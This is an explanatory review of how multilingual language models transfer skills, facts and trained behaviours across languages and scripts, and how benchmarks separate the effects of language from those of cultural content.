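When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on English and tested them on XTREME, XLM-R generally scored higher in Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, than in other families. It did particularly badly in Japanese, Korean, Sino-Tibetan languages such as Chinese, and Niger-Congo languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. mBERT showed much the same pattern, and it also recognized names more accurately in Latin script than in Chinese or Japanese characters. The differences between languages were fairly small on XNLI and PAWS-X and much larger on the other tasks.

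mBERT also did better in languages with more Wikipedia articles. The correlation between its score in a language and the number of articles was about 0.8 on most tasks, but only about 0.35 on part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition. Squaring these correlations shows that article counts account for about 64% of the variation between languages on most tasks, but only about 12% on those two.

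### Why the predictors are entangled

Languages close to English also tend to have a lot of text online. Swedish shares English's family, script and basic word order, and it has a large Wikipedia. Yoruba belongs to another family and has the smallest Wikipedia in mBERT's training data. If a model does better in Swedish than in Yoruba, any of these differences could be the reason.

Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, tried to separate them statistically. They trained mBERT and the smaller XLM-R on English examples of five tasks, then compared the scores in 10 to 14 other languages with several possible predictors. The table gives correlations with three of these: how similar the language's syntax is to English syntax, how much text in the language the model was pretrained on, and how similar the language's sounds are to English sounds.

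| Task | Syntax, mBERT | Text, mBERT | Syntax, XLM-R | Text, XLM-R | Sounds, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Named entities | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| NLI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Question answering | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Lauscher and colleagues concluded that similarity to English matters most for tagging and parsing, while the amount of text matters more for inference and question answering. But similarity of sounds (the last column) was the best predictor on four of the five tasks, even though XLM-R learns only from text and the ratio of consonants to vowels in speech is an unlikely cause of its errors. It is probably a proxy for something else, and the other predictors could be too. The samples are also tiny. With 12 languages, a correlation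 of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9, so most of the differences in the table could be chance. The underlying scores also contain an error, since Hindi and Hebrew have identical losses on parsing, tagging and named entities for both models.

Individual languages support the conclusion better than the correlations do. On NLI, mBERT lost 13.6 points in Chinese and 13.5 in Russian, although Russian is related to English and Chinese is not. On tagging, it lost 38.0 points in Chinese but 16.0 in Russian. Hindi and Urdu are also related to English, but on NLI mBERT lost more in them than in Chinese, which has far more text.

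To separate the causes properly, researchers have to change one property of a language while keeping the others fixed, which they can do with artificial languages but not with any pair of natural ones.

### Artificial languages: script and word order

*When is BERT Multilingual?* creates artificial languages from English, French, Hindi and Arabic text. One version replaces every token with a new symbol, which imitates a change of script. Others reverse each sentence, shuffle its words or rearrange them to follow another language's grammar, so "Sara ate apples" might become "Sara apples ate". The researchers pretrained a small encoder on the original and artificial text together, fine-tuned it on a task in the original language and tested it in the artificial one. Both languages have the same amount of text on the same topics, so neither factor can explain a loss in performance.

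When only the script changed, the encoder did about as well as one fine-tuned directly on the artificial language. But when the word order also differed, having no tokens in common with the original lowered tagging scores by more than 40 points. Shared tokens presumably help an encoder match two languages whose sentence patterns differ. K and colleagues used only English as the source and changed only its script, which may explain why they found that vocabulary overlap hardly mattered.

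The effect of script could still be larger between natural languages, because a Thai word may have several English translations or none, whereas every new symbol in the artificial languages corresponds to exactly one original token. However, *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) reports a similar result for natural languages. The researchers pretrained a model on English alone, froze everything except its token vectors, and learned new vectors from text in a second language. They then fine-tuned the model on an English task and swapped in the new vectors. On XNLI and two other classification tasks, the resulting model was competitive with one pretrained on both languages together, even though the two languages shared no token vectors.

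XTREME's tagging results show the effect of word order in natural languages. English puts an adjective before its noun, as in "the round table", and French usually puts it after, as in "la table ronde". French text may therefore contain tag sequences that are absent from a tagger's English training data. Hu and colleagues compared mBERT's accuracy on three-tag sequences that had and had not appeared in the English training set. On familiar sequences, mBERT scored 90.3% in English and 50.6% on average in other languages. On unfamiliar ones, it scored 63.0% and 12.1%. Unfamiliar order makes tagging harder, but it can't be the only problem, because the gap between English and the other languages was almost 40 points even on familiar sequences.

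### More text, or a larger relative

The best evidence that the amount of text matters comes from training a model on more text in a single language, because the language's family, script and word order stay the same. Continued pretraining on Quechua, for example, raised XLM-R's accuracy on AmericasNLI by about 25 points.

Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, tested whether small languages also suffer from sharing a model with a hundred others. They fine-tuned models on labeled data in each language, so their results measure how well mBERT represents a language, not how well it transfers from English. On named entities in 99 languages, mBERT did much worse than an older system without pretraining in the 30% of languages with the smallest Wikipedias. They then pretrained separate models for four languages. The best Mongolian model scored 58.9, against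 64.7 for mBERT, and the best Yoruba model scored 80.2, against 80.5. Sharing a model therefore didn't hurt these languages, and a lack of text is the more likely cause of their low scores. Each separate model was trained on a single graphics card for about 20 hours, so longer training might have helped somewhat, although the Mongolian and Yoruba models had already begun to overfit.

Adding a related language to the pretraining data gave small gains. Adding Dutch to an Afrikaans model raised its named-entity score from 90.9 to 91.9, and adding Lithuanian to a Latvian model raised its score from 93.0 to 93.2. Dutch is closely related to Afrikaans but also has more than ten times as much text, and the experiment included no unrelated language with the same amount of text, so it doesn't separate the effect of relatedness from the effect of more text.

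A regression in the same paper shows how misleading such data can be without an experiment. When the size of a language's Wikipedia was the only predictor, each doubling was associated with a rise of 1.5 points on named entities. When Wu and Dredze also included the number of labeled examples, each doubling of Wikipedia size was associated with a fall of 1.4 points, although more Wikipedia text is unlikely to make a model worse. The labeled examples came from Wikipedia too, so the two predictors were correlated and the regression could not reliably separate their effects.

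Adding labeled examples in the target language helps tagging much more than NLI. In Lauscher and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 labeled sentences raised mBERT's average tagging accuracy from 67.2% to 92.6%, but 1,000 labeled pairs raised its NLI accuracy only from 65.9% to 68.2%. mBERT had evidently learned most of what it needed about these languages for tagging during pretraining, but had not learned to apply it to them from fine-tuning on English. For NLI, the main limit seems to be how well the encoder has learned the language itself, which more pretraining text would improve.

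### Words split into many tokens

A multilingual encoder has to divide a limited vocabulary of tokens among about a hundred languages. Common English words usually get a token each, while words in other languages often end up in several pieces. The problem is worst in languages that build long words from many parts. For example, the Turkish word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") is a noun with three suffixes. Ideally a tokenizer would split it between those parts, but one with few Turkish tokens may cut it into meaningless fragments.

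Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, compared mBERT with single-language models in nine languages, fine-tuning and testing each model in the same language. On a measure of parsing accuracy, mBERT scored 5.7 points below the single-language model in Finnish and 5.8 points below in Turkish. Both languages often build long words by adding several suffixes to a stem. In English, Chinese and Japanese, the difference was less than a point.

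The single-language models differed from mBERT in both training data and tokenizer. To separate the two effects, Rust and colleagues pretrained new models on the same text, giving some a tokenizer made for the language and others mBERT's. They concluded that the tokenizer mattered about as much as the amount of text. Giving mBERT the specialized tokenizer also improved its results on almost every task in almost every language. These results are strong evidence that splitting words badly makes an encoder worse, but they don't show how much of the loss in transfer from English comes from tokenization.

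Most of mBERT's loss on Japanese probably comes from transfer rather than from its tokenizer, and word order is a likely cause. After training on Japanese labels, mBERT tagged 97.8% of words correctly, almost the same as the single-language model's 98.1%, so it can represent Japanese well enough to tag it. After training on English labels, it reached only about 50% in Lauscher and colleagues' tests.

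Tokenization may explain why XLM-R did even worse. It was pretrained on much more Japanese and Chinese text than mBERT, but after training on English it tagged only 19% of Japanese words and 27% of Chinese words correctly. Neither language puts spaces between words, and the two models split such text differently.

### Facts learned in another script

Researchers can use tests of factual recall to study recent language models without assuming that the models learned everything in English. ECLeKTic, which Piratla and colleagues used, takes questions from single-language Wikipedia articles and provides each one in 12 languages. MultiLoKo has locally written questions in 31 languages, along with translated versions.

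Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, gave both sets to five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They then fitted a regression to predict whether an answer would be correct. The predictors included the model, the source language, and the model's score on the reading test Belebele in the question's language, which measured how well the model understood that language. The regression also included whether the question's language and the source language were the same, belonged to the same family or shared a script.

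Sharing a script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. After the regression controlled for script, neither sharing a language family nor using the same language had a statistically significant effect. This result suggests that a model that reads Indonesian and Spanish equally well should recall a fact from an Indonesian article about as easily in Spanish as in Indonesian, but less easily in Hindi.

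The amount of text still matters in this account, because models read worse in languages with little text. Each extra point on Belebele was associated with roughly one more point on each of the two tests.

The evidence that script matters more than family is weaker than the two similar estimates suggest. Seven of ECLeKTic's 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, and six of those seven are Indo-European. The other five languages each have their own writing system, so no two of them fully share a script. To separate script from family, the regression therefore relies mostly on Indonesian, which shares only the script of those six, and Hindi, which shares only their family. The same result on MultiLoKo, which covers more languages, provides some support. Rare names are also harder to translate between scripts, so some of the translated questions may be ambiguous.

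Bandarkar and colleagues tested whether names were the problem by starting each model's reasoning with the question's key name in its original language. The control used the same opening without the name. The table gives accuracy on ECLeKTic.

| Model | Different script, control | Different script, with name | Same script, control | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3 | 20.7 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
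| Qwen3-235B | 26.1 | 28.6 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6 | 24.7 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

The name helped more when the scripts differed, and it closed about a quarter of the average gap between the two kinds of question. Translation quality can't fully explain this, because the questions were the same with and without the name. But about three-quarters of the gap remained, so either the models have other difficulties with script or the gap has other causes.

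### Wrong beliefs or uncertain answers

Piratla and colleagues asked what kind of error a model makes when it fails to recall in one language a fact it learned in another. Suppose a model has learned from Hindi text that Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992. If it could not access that fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers would be unrelated to 1992, and they call such errors biased. If it can access the fact in Hebrew but with less confidence, its answers should scatter around 1992, in which case the errors are unbiased and the problem is variance.

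In their model of this process, each possible answer k has a score z(k), and the probability of giving that answer is

p(k) = exp(α z(k)) / [sum of exp(α z(j)) over all answers j].

The scale α controls how confident the model is. With unbiased errors, the scores are the same in both languages but α is smaller in the target language, which flattens the probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. With biased errors, a different answer has the highest score.

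A smaller α can cause a large gap even when the model ranks the right answer first in both languages. Take a question with ten possible answers, where the model gives the correct one 90% of the time in Hindi and the other nine are equally likely. The correct answer is then 81 times as likely as any other. Halving α reduces this ratio to its square root, 9, so in Hebrew the model is right only 9/(9 + 9) = 50% of the time. If the model gave the correct answer 99% of the time in Hindi, it would be right 77% of the time in Hebrew, and the gap would be 22 points instead of 40.

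Asking a question many times in each language and taking the most common answer can test whether errors are biased. If they are unbiased, the answers in the two languages should converge, but if they are biased, the disagreement should become clearer. Piratla and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times. The combined answers in the source and target languages grew steadily closer as samples were added. Answers also matched across languages more often on questions where the model was confident in the source language, as the theory predicts. The researchers estimated that errors were unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of questions from a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question.

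Those percentages are shares of all the questions, including ones that a model gets right in both languages or wrong in both, so they don't mean that variance causes 90% or 95% of the gap. If a model scored 80% in the source language and 75% in the target, biased errors on 5% of the questions could account for the entire gap. The Kreeda Bharti example also fits the theory poorly. With sampling randomness turned off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986, although its sampled answers averaged 1991.7. Piratla and colleagues suggest that turning off the randomness introduced a bias.

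Their other results still make it unlikely that most facts are accessible in only one language. Adding five translations of each question to the prompt raised the share of ECLeKTic questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages from 50.9% to 54.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's share from 23.7% to 35.7%. Models also answered a question about Pavagadh, a place in India, correctly in almost every language, although the name appears online only in Hindi, English and Korean.

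The script and variance explanations are compatible. A name in an unfamiliar script could leave a model less certain which person or place it refers to, and so make its answers more variable. Piratla and colleagues also tested translated questions that kept names in their source-language form. This closed 60% to 70% of the gap for Gemini 2.0 models, much more than Bandarkar and colleagues achieved by adding the name to the reasoning of other models. Both results suggest that recognizing names is a large part of the difficulty.

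### Fine-tuning on Arabic

If relatedness helps transfer, fine-tuning on Arabic should improve accuracy more in other Semitic languages than in unrelated ones. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026) fine-tuned seven language models on 4,800 Belebele questions in six Arabic dialects. They then tested the models on 100 other questions in each of three Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). The table shows one model that gained a lot and one that gained little. The last row for each model gives its accuracy without fine-tuning when it could reason before answering.

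| Model | Hebrew | Amharic | Maltese | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41 | 30 | 32 | 55 | 56 | 58 |
| After Arabic training | 85 | 52 | 73 | 84 | 88 | 91 |
| With reasoning instead | 88 | 61 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91 | 75 | 87 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
| After Arabic training | 94 | 81 | 89 | 93 | 94 | 92 |
| With reasoning instead | 87 | 75 | 88 | 88 | 94 | 93 |

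GPT-OSS-120B gained 33 points in French, which is not closely related to Arabic. It gained even more on average from reasoning, which involved no Arabic training. The model could evidently read these languages already but did badly when it had to give the number of an answer immediately. Practice in any language might have fixed that. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B behaved similarly, and the other four models gained 1.3 points or less on average.

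In a regression that controlled for starting accuracy, the Semitic languages gained 8.2 points less than the others. This doesn't show that relatedness is harmful, because Amharic may account for much of the difference. GPT-OSS-120B had the most room to improve in Amharic but gained the least there. Learning how to give an answer doesn't help a model much if it has trouble reading the passage.

Haj Ahmed and colleagues also found no advantage from a similar script, but they tested something different from Bandarkar and colleagues. Hebrew and Arabic are both written mainly with consonants, but they use different letters. None of the six test languages uses the Arabic alphabet, so the study can't show whether sharing an alphabet helps.

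### Whether the task explains the disagreement

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the conflict in the results on script. In NLI and reading comprehension, the input contains the information the model needs, so the model can do well in a new script if it understands the language. To recall a fact, it has to connect a name in one script with something it learned in another. That would explain why a new script did little harm in the artificial-language experiment but a good deal of harm on ECLeKTic. The models also differed, so this explanation isn't proven. A direct test would give one model reading and recall questions that use the same names.

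Differences in task also explain part of the conflict between findings on language family. For encoders, relatedness and word order mattered most in tagging and parsing, which depend on how a language arranges its words. Haj Ahmed and colleagues tested only reading, so the large benefit of African source languages for finding African names is compatible with the Arabic result. Newer models have also improved. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B scored within five points of its French score in Japanese and Korean, but 35 points below it in Amharic, which has far less text online.

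*Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) did find a pattern like the one on XTREME. The researchers fine-tuned seven Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, each time on one task in one language. This raised scores on the same task in other languages by 1.6 points on average. But Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Yoruba lost accuracy on average when the models were trained in another language, and training in any of these five tended to lower scores in other languages. Turkish was the best source language, followed by Dutch and Ukrainian. The three belong to different branches or families, and Ukrainian uses Cyrillic, so neither relatedness nor script explains why they did well.

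The choice of tests may explain some of the losses. Japanese, Swahili and Thai are in the mathematics test MGSM, where training in one language lowered scores in the others by an average of 3.2 points. But Korean and Yoruba are not in MGSM, so their losses must have another cause.

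## Is the difference one of language or of culture?

A model can do worse in German than in English because it reads German less well, or because the German questions are about Germany. Translating an English test changes its language but not its content, so the German version of an American law exam is still about American law. Questions that Germans wrote for their own exams differ from American ones in both language and content, so either could cause a low score.

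### Two languages and two countries

To separate the effect of language from that of culture, researchers need questions about each country in each language. For example, they could ask in both English and German about the minimum age for buying beer, which is 21 in the United States and 16 in Germany.

| | Asked in English | Asked in German |
|---|---|---|
| About the United States | How old must you be to buy beer in the US? (21) | Wie alt muss man in den USA sein, um Bier zu kaufen? (21) |
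| About Germany | How old must you be to buy beer in Germany? (16) | Wie alt muss man in Deutschland sein, um Bier zu kaufen? (16) |

The questions in each row have the same content, so a difference in score between them comes from the language, as long as the translation is good. The questions in each column are in the same language, so a difference comes from the content, including how hard the questions are. A translated benchmark covers only the top row. Two natively written tests correspond to the top left and bottom right cells, so comparing them mixes the effects of language and content.

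The four scores also reveal whether German helps more with questions about Germany than with questions about the US. If s(de, US) is the score on questions about the US asked in German, and so on, this interaction is

I = [s(de, DE) − s(en, DE)] − [s(de, US) − s(en, US)].

It can be positive even if the model does worse in German on both kinds of question.

Each question in the table names a country. Without "in Deutschland", the German question has no single right answer, and a test translated from English with its American answer key would mark 16 as wrong. This change in the correct answer is concept shift, and it can happen within one language, since the answer in English is 21 in the US but 18 in the UK. The annotation guidelines in *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) classify two answers as a cultural discrepancy if both can be true in different places, and as a contradiction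 only if they can't both be true anywhere.

### Everyday life in 16 places

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 500 question templates about everyday life, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. They put the questions to people in 16 countries and regions, covering 13 languages, and normally asked five people per question in each place. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of their answers. On average, 3.16 of the five people gave the most common answer, so many of these questions have several good answers even within one country.

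Questions about places where English isn't the main language exist in both English and the local language. On average, models did better in the local language when it was Spanish or Chinese, but better in English when the local language was Azerbaijani, Sundanese or Amharic. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 17 more pairs of language and place. These are some of GPT-4.1's scores.

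| Questions about | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Morocco (in Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 |
| Ireland (in Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 |

Asking in French rather than English raised the score by 11 points, and asking in Irish lowered it by 19. The Egyptian and Moroccan rows show the effect of content. GPT-4.1 scored 14.8 points lower on Morocco than on Egypt when asked in English, and 33.4 points lower when asked in Arabic. The extra 18.6 points may have to do with Moroccan Arabic. For example, Moroccans may have answered with dialect words that GPT-4.1 didn't use. The scoring requires an exact match after some normalization, so it can also reject a correct English answer that translates the name of a dish differently.

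BLEnD's questions about the US are only in English. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to translate them into six other languages, completing the two-by-two design. Averaged over eight models, scores on questions about China were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. Scores in the local language were 15.7 points higher than in English for Indonesia and about a point lower for Iran. The country a question was about also mattered, especially for weaker models. When asked in Spanish, Llama 3 8B scored 74.5 on questions about the US and 58.9 on questions about Spain, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.0 and 81.0.

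Korean provides another comparison with the language held fixed. GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on questions about North Korea than on questions about South Korea, and many of its wrong answers about the North described life in the South.

### Cultural labels in Global-MMLU

Global-MMLU is a translated test, but its labels show which questions depend on cultural or regional knowledge. Singh and colleagues had 200 paid and volunteer annotators review 2,850 of MMLU's English questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people reviewed each question and tagged it if it required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers chose the same tag. This gave 792 culturally sensitive questions, or 28% of the sample, and 2,058 culturally agnostic ones.

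Most of the sensitive questions are about the West. Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the culture tags, and North America and Europe for 84.9% of the region tags. About 24% of the sample therefore requires knowledge of the West. The paper's summary gives 28%, but that figure includes sensitive questions about every part of the world.

Sensitivity also depends heavily on the subject. The annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as sensitive, but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. They marked every question in "Moral Scenarios", whose instructions refer to moral standards in the US. Because the instructions name the country, the answers remain correct in Hindi, but the Hindi test then measures what a model knows about American morals.

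Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample in each language, then checked how the order changed on each kind of question. On average, 3.4 models changed rank on the culturally agnostic questions, moving 3.7 places in total, while 5.7 models changed rank on the culturally sensitive questions, moving 7.3 places in total.

This is weaker evidence of cultural bias than it seems. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking on them was bound to stay closer to the overall one. Scores on the sensitive questions are also noisier because there are fewer of them. For a model that gets 60% right, the margin of error is about 3.4 points on the sensitive questions and 2.1 on the agnostic ones. And 56% of the sensitive questions are from the humanities, compared with 10% of the agnostic ones, so a model that is good at history would move up the ranking on sensitive questions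 whichever country the history was about. A fairer test would compare sensitive and agnostic questions within a subject.

### Questions from local exams

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions from exams in 52 countries and 44 languages. The exams include school, university, professional certification and driving tests. The researchers labeled whole exams, not single questions, by how much they depend on a region. About 34% of the questions, such as those in mathematics, should have the same answer everywhere. Another 19% concern local laws and procedures, 16% concern history or culture, and 30% may depend on the region in less obvious ways, as business practices do.

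GPT-4o scored about 77% on a sample of 22,635 questions from INCLUDE. Telling it to consider the region's characteristics didn't raise its score. INCLUDE has no English versions of its questions, so a low score in Greek could come from the language or from the questions being about Greece.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) expanded the benchmark to 91 languages and 86 countries. It used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English and to sort the questions into four types. Some questions have the same answer everywhere, and some, such as those about speed limits and voting ages, have answers that vary by country. The other two types ask for fixed facts about a place, which are either well documented in English or found mainly in local sources. In a sample, people chose the same type as GPT-5.5 for 76% of the questions. The table leaves out the questions whose answers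 vary by country.

| Model | Same everywhere: English | Original language | Well-documented facts: English | Original language | Mainly local sources: English | Original language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 63.4 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.5 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 86.4 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 60.8 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.8 | 56.7 | 73.0 | 65.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
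| Qwen 3 32B | 71.6 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 62.7 | 45.1 | 43.1 |

Every model did much worse on facts found mainly in local sources than on well-documented ones, whichever language the question was in. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude did better in the original language, while Llama and Qwen did better in English.

The commercial models also did better in the original language on questions with the same answer everywhere. A physics question shouldn't be easier in Swahili than in English, so errors in the English translations probably explain part of that advantage. People did not fully check GPT-5.5's translations, and they checked only some of its labels.

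### When readers disagree about the label

A law answers the beer question, but no law determines whether a sentence is flattering or rude. The English word "ambition" can be translated into Chinese as "xióngxīn", which is a compliment, or "yěxīn", which often suggests a hunger for power. If the translator picks "yěxīn", the sentiment changes because the Chinese sentence has a different meaning. If the translation is perfect and Chinese readers still think less of an ambitious colleague than American readers do, the change is cultural. Language and culture both affect politeness too. A German translator of "Can you send me the file?" has to choose between the formal "Sie" and the informal "du", while English has only "you". But whether "Sie" sounds courteous or cold between colleagues depends on the workplace.

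For tasks like these, the two-by-two design has to vary the readers instead of the country in the question. Bilingual readers from both countries would need to label both versions. A simpler option is to keep the language fixed and change only the readers. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compares hate-speech labels from five English-speaking countries. Agreement was lowest between Singapore and South Africa and between Singapore and the UK. Since everyone labeled English posts, translation can't explain the disagreement. *D3CODE* (2024) groups people by their moral values as well as by region, and finds that both kinds of group differ in how they label offensive text. A country's majority label can therefore hide a good deal of disagreement within it.

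Native Arabic speakers can disagree sharply about whether an answer is culturally appropriate. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) had native speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria rate six models' answers to 1,623 sensitive questions. Three people rated the cultural appropriateness of each answer from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. Pairs of ratings were within a point of each other 74% of the time, but on the most contested answers people gave both 1s and 5s, with coherent reasons for each. An average of 3 can therefore mean that everyone found an answer mediocre or that they disagreed completely.

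The explanations also show whether people objected to a model's stance or to its knowledge. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.84, and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, scored 3.83. When people gave Gemini a low rating, 28% of their explanations mentioned a secular or Western framing and 6% mentioned errors of fact or scripture. For Fanar, 6% mentioned the framing and 29% mentioned errors.

A single instruction to answer from Arab cultural norms raised Gemini's score to 4.57, as measured by a program trained on the human ratings. Gemini could evidently adopt the expected stance but didn't do so by default. Answers that score higher fit widely held norms better, but they aren't necessarily right, especially where Arabic speakers disagree.

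### Can language and culture be separated at all?

Some scholars argue that language and culture create each other, so it makes no sense to measure them separately. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) cites this view, along with linguists who think language has little influence on culture. For language models, some evidence supports the first view. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that changing the language of an open-ended question changed the cultural context that models used in their answers.

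If so, the effect of language depends on the content of the questions, and there is no single number for it. But the two-by-two design can still put limits on each effect. In INCLUDE-2.0, Llama 3.1 70B scored 66.8% in English on questions with the same answer everywhere and 45.3% in the original languages on facts found mainly in local sources. That is a difference of 21.5 points, and there are two ways to divide it:

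- Changing the language first costs 10.1 points, and then changing the content costs 11.4.
- Changing the content first costs 21.2 points, and then changing the language costs 0.3.

Language therefore accounts for 0.3 to 10.1 points of the difference and content for 11.4 to 21.2. Content matters more for Llama by either calculation. These ranges are only as reliable as the four scores used to calculate them. Translation errors can distort the effect of language, and the effect of content includes the added difficulty of obscure questions.

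Comparing countries that share a language is another way to separate language from culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that a language can stand in for its dominant culture, but notes that French is also the language of Senegal and that some Egyptians write online in English. INCLUDE-2.0 suggests that the assumption is rough even for Spanish. Asking in Spanish instead of English helped more than average with local facts about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average with local facts about Panama and Uruguay.

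### Facts a model lacks and facts it fails to retrieve

Asking in both languages also helps distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it can't retrieve in one of them. On 13.6% of INCLUDE-2.0's questions about local facts, 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language. Romanou and colleagues infer that most of this knowledge is missing from the models altogether. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these chance-level questions.

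Other facts are stored in a model but hard to retrieve. Hupkes and Bogoychev looked at the locally written MultiLoKo questions that a model answered correctly in the local language, in English or in both. Even the best models answered fewer than half of these correctly in both. Translation problems may explain some of the mismatches, but the models could evidently give many facts in only one of the two languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that searching for an answer across several languages improved every model tested.

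It is less clear which language gives better access to local knowledge. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, studied this with about 80 models and 13 languages. They assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)),

where b is the difficulty of the question and θ is the model's ability with that kind of question in that language. They then compared abilities:

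- Global gap = ability in the local language minus ability in English, on culturally agnostic questions
- Local gap = the same difference on questions about the local culture
- Knowledge gap = local gap minus global gap

The knowledge gap is the interaction from the two-by-two design, measured in ability instead of accuracy. The global gap averaged −0.79, enough to reduce a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English to 51% in the local language. The local gap varied in sign, but the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models usually access local knowledge better through the local language, but that their weaker command of that language often hides this advantage.

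However, the design exaggerates the knowledge gap. The agnostic questions came from Global-MMLU, so their local-language versions were translations. The questions about local culture came from local tests, so their English versions were translations. If translation lowers measured ability by t, the global gap is too low by t and the local gap is too high by t, which makes the knowledge gap too high by 2t. To produce a knowledge gap of 0.7, which is typical of the study's averages, translation would have to lower a model's accuracy by almost nine points on questions it otherwise gets right half the time. Thellmann and colleagues estimated a drop of about four points for machine-translated benchmarks, which would explain roughly half of the gap.

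INCLUDE-2.0 largely avoids this problem because all its translations go from the local language into English, so an equal loss on both kinds of question would cancel out. Using questions that have the same answer everywhere as the baseline, the interaction between language and content for the five models in the table above was 5.2 to 9.8 points for facts found mainly in local sources and −2.6 to 2.5 points for well-documented facts. The local language therefore seems to give better access to knowledge that is scarce in English, although some of the advantage may arise because local terms are harder to translate.

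A model can also know a local fact, understand the language and still give an American answer. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. Asked in Japanese what color pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". They also tested seven models on questions with two possible answers, one of which fit the local culture. Models usually scored at least 10 points higher when the question was in English and began with "I live in", followed by the country, than when it was in the local language with no country named. The difference was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B.

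That comparison changes the language as well as the context. But adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap, so the main problem was probably the missing context. "Orange" is also not clearly a mistake, since someone writing in Japanese may live in California. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests models on conversations that contain clues to the user's background, in tasks such as choosing units of measurement. Models could work out the background but often failed to use it in their answers, while people from most of the cultures tested responded appropriately 80% to 90% of the time.

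## Do behaviors trained in English appear in other languages?

Benchmarks such as XNLI and Global-MMLU measure whether a model can give the right answer. Behavior is what a model tends to do when it could respond in many ways, such as how long its answers are, whether it insults people, or what it advises in a family quarrel. Accuracy and behavior are connected, because a model has to understand a Thai instruction to follow it. But a high test score in Thai is only indirect evidence of how the model will behave with Thai users.

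Training in English can change a model's behavior in other languages with little effect on its accuracy. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used English examples to train a 7.1-billion-parameter version of the open model BLOOM to write less toxic text. They tested it with provocative prompts in 17 languages. The chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts at a prompt fell from 49.2% to 14.5%. On three accuracy tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, every score changed by less than 0.7 points, so those tests would not have revealed the change in behavior.

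To measure how well a behavior transfers, we need to know how common it was before the training as well as after. If b₀(l) and b₁(l) are its rates in language l before and after training in English, the share of the English effect that carries over is

T(l) = [b₁(l) − b₀(l)] / [b₁(en) − b₀(en)].

A value of 1 means the behavior changed as much in language l as in English, and 0 means it didn't change in l at all. Without the "before" rates, a behavior the model already had would look like successful transfer. For released models like Claude or GPT, whose training languages are mostly unknown, outsiders usually have only the "after" rates. The best evidence therefore comes from experiments where researchers do the English training themselves, although these mostly use models that are small and old by the standards of 2026.

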